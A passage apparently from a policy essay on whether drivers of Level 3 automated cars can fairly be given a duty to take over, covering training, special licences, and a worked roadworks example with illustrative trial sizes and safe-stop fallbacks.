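Ratings of this kind could also mislead a regulator. Participants felt that the car understood them better when the wheel resisted them less, although the software followed a fixed path and did not understand them. A carmaker could therefore raise its ratings by making the wheel resist less. Because the participants were all young and none wore glasses under the virtual-reality headset, the experiment provides little evidence about which drivers a duty would exclude.

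Questionnaires are still worth including in a trial because they can show whether drivers realise that they are responsible. If drivers don't realise this, the duty has already failed, regardless of how they react. But a driver may be confident and still unable to do the task, so the trial also has to test whether she can do it.

### Training and special licences

If too few drivers pass, the government could train them. The earlier evidence showed that practice shortens takeovers, and *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* cites simulator experiments by Payre in which training made ordinary drivers better at recovering manual control. This isn't surprising, because a takeover is a short, definite skill. EUCAR's suggestions for teaching it include lessons from the dealer, online material and virtual reality.

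Watching the road for an hour may be harder to teach. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who urged that monitoring be neither a key task for drivers nor part of their future training. The examiners thought it would take extensive training and personal qualities that not everybody has. Some preferred people to learn from experience, but that leaves open who is responsible while they are still inexperienced. Eleven opinions don't prove that monitoring can't be taught, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues conclude that we should seriously try to train people to use automated cars. But examiners know what ordinary learners can absorb, and their doubts fit the experiments in which motivated volunteers still lost vigilance.

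The examiners also complained that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure buyers understand the systems already on sale. That is much easier to fix, because makers could keep the automation locked until a new owner has completed a short lesson and a few practice takeovers.

A special licence would go further, though the case for it is based more on reasoning than on trials. It could raise performance by making people practise and by keeping out those who fail. Suppose 90 per cent of applicants can do a task, and all of them pass the examination, along with a fifth of the others. Then about 98 per cent of licence holders can do it, even if nobody has learned anything. People who fail also find out that they can't do the task before they hurt somebody, which partly answers the complaint that drivers would be blamed for an inability they didn't know they had.

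But an examination measures what a driver can do when she is trying hard, such as taking over in ten seconds. It couldn't test whether she will still be watching the road next winter. A licence for supervising a Level 2 car might do harm if courts took it as proof that the holder could have noticed the truck. It would also shut out some older and disabled people, so a government should require one only where redesigning the car wouldn't solve the problem.

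### Resuming control before motorway roadworks

Suppose a carmaker wants to sell a Level 3 car that drives itself on motorways at 120 kilometres per hour but can't handle roadworks. The driver would have a duty to take over before each set of roadworks. The figures in this example are illustrative.

The maker first has to state the task. Suppose the car's map shows the first beacons of some roadworks two kilometres ahead, which gives the driver one minute at 120 km/h. In that time she must put away what she is holding, look at the road, take the wheel and slow to the limit posted for the roadworks. If a crew has just set out the beacons and the map doesn't show them, she may have eight seconds, and responding in that time is a separate duty that needs its own test.

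Tests should include bad conditions: darkness, rain, a lorry hiding the signs, two lanes merging into one, and a driver who has been absorbed in a film for an hour. The participants should represent everyone the maker will allow to use the system, including people of 80, people with poor hearing and people who drive with hand controls.

The success rate depends on what happens after a failure:

*injuries per year = requests per year × share missed × chance that a miss injures someone*

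Suppose the cars make a million of these requests a year and drivers miss 1 per cent, or 10,000. If the car switches off after a missed request, and one miss in ten injures somebody, there are 1,000 injuries. If it makes a safe stop instead, and only one stop in 10,000 injures somebody, there is one injury. To keep injuries that low without the safe stop, drivers would have to answer 99.999 per cent of requests, and supporting that figure would take a trial of about 300,000 drivers with no failures. No company will run such a trial. The maker therefore has to provide the safe stop, and it is then reasonable to aim for drivers answering 99 per cent of requests.

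That means testing 299 drivers, each given a single unannounced request after at least an hour. The test should count any takeover that endangers someone as a failure, using Naujoks and colleagues' scale or a similar one. There is good reason to expect a pass, since all 26 people in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took over well within a minute, but 26 successes alone support a success rate of only about 89 per cent. The maker should also test at least 59 people over 75, because 59 successes without a failure would support a rate of 95 per cent for the oldest drivers.

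Makers can expect some drivers to fall asleep and others to keep watching a film once they learn that the car always stops by itself. A maker can check for this misuse by lending cars to volunteers for a few months and recording how late they respond to requests. If people start to wait for the last warning, the maker could disable automated driving for the rest of the trip after a missed request.

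The burden on the driver is small if roadworks are rare. She can't sleep or drink, and she loses a few minutes of reading at each one. But if there are roadworks every 20 kilometres, she has to take over six times an hour, and many people would rather drive the whole way themselves. The maker should tell buyers this, and the car should warn her before the trip if the route has that many roadworks.

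The fallback needs care because roadworks often close the hard shoulder, and a car stopped in a lane just before the beacons endangers the workers and everybody behind it. If the driver hasn't responded after 30 seconds, the car still has a kilometre left. It needs about 280 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, which leaves about 700 metres to reach the shoulder before it ends. If the car can't change lanes by itself, it should ask the driver earlier or not operate on that stretch.

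With these provisions, the one-minute duty looks fair, but the eight-second duty does not, at least as the only protection. When Schömig and colleagues cut the time in their beacon test from 8 seconds to 5.5, drivers reacted faster and more forcefully, but may not have had time to understand the scene. They chose eight seconds because it allows a considered decision, but that doesn't show that 99 per cent of drivers will make a safe one. For beacons that aren't on the map, the car should be able to stop without the driver's help, though that help can still be useful.

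After launch, the maker should report how many requests drivers answered, how many they missed, and how often the car stopped, broken down by age group where owners agree to share their age. A fleet that makes a million requests a year will soon produce better evidence than any trial. EUCAR also asks developers to check for misuse and loss of driving skill once a system is on sale. If drivers miss 3 per cent of requests instead of 1 per cent, the regulator should require a longer warning or suspend the feature before anyone prosecutes a driver for responding too late.
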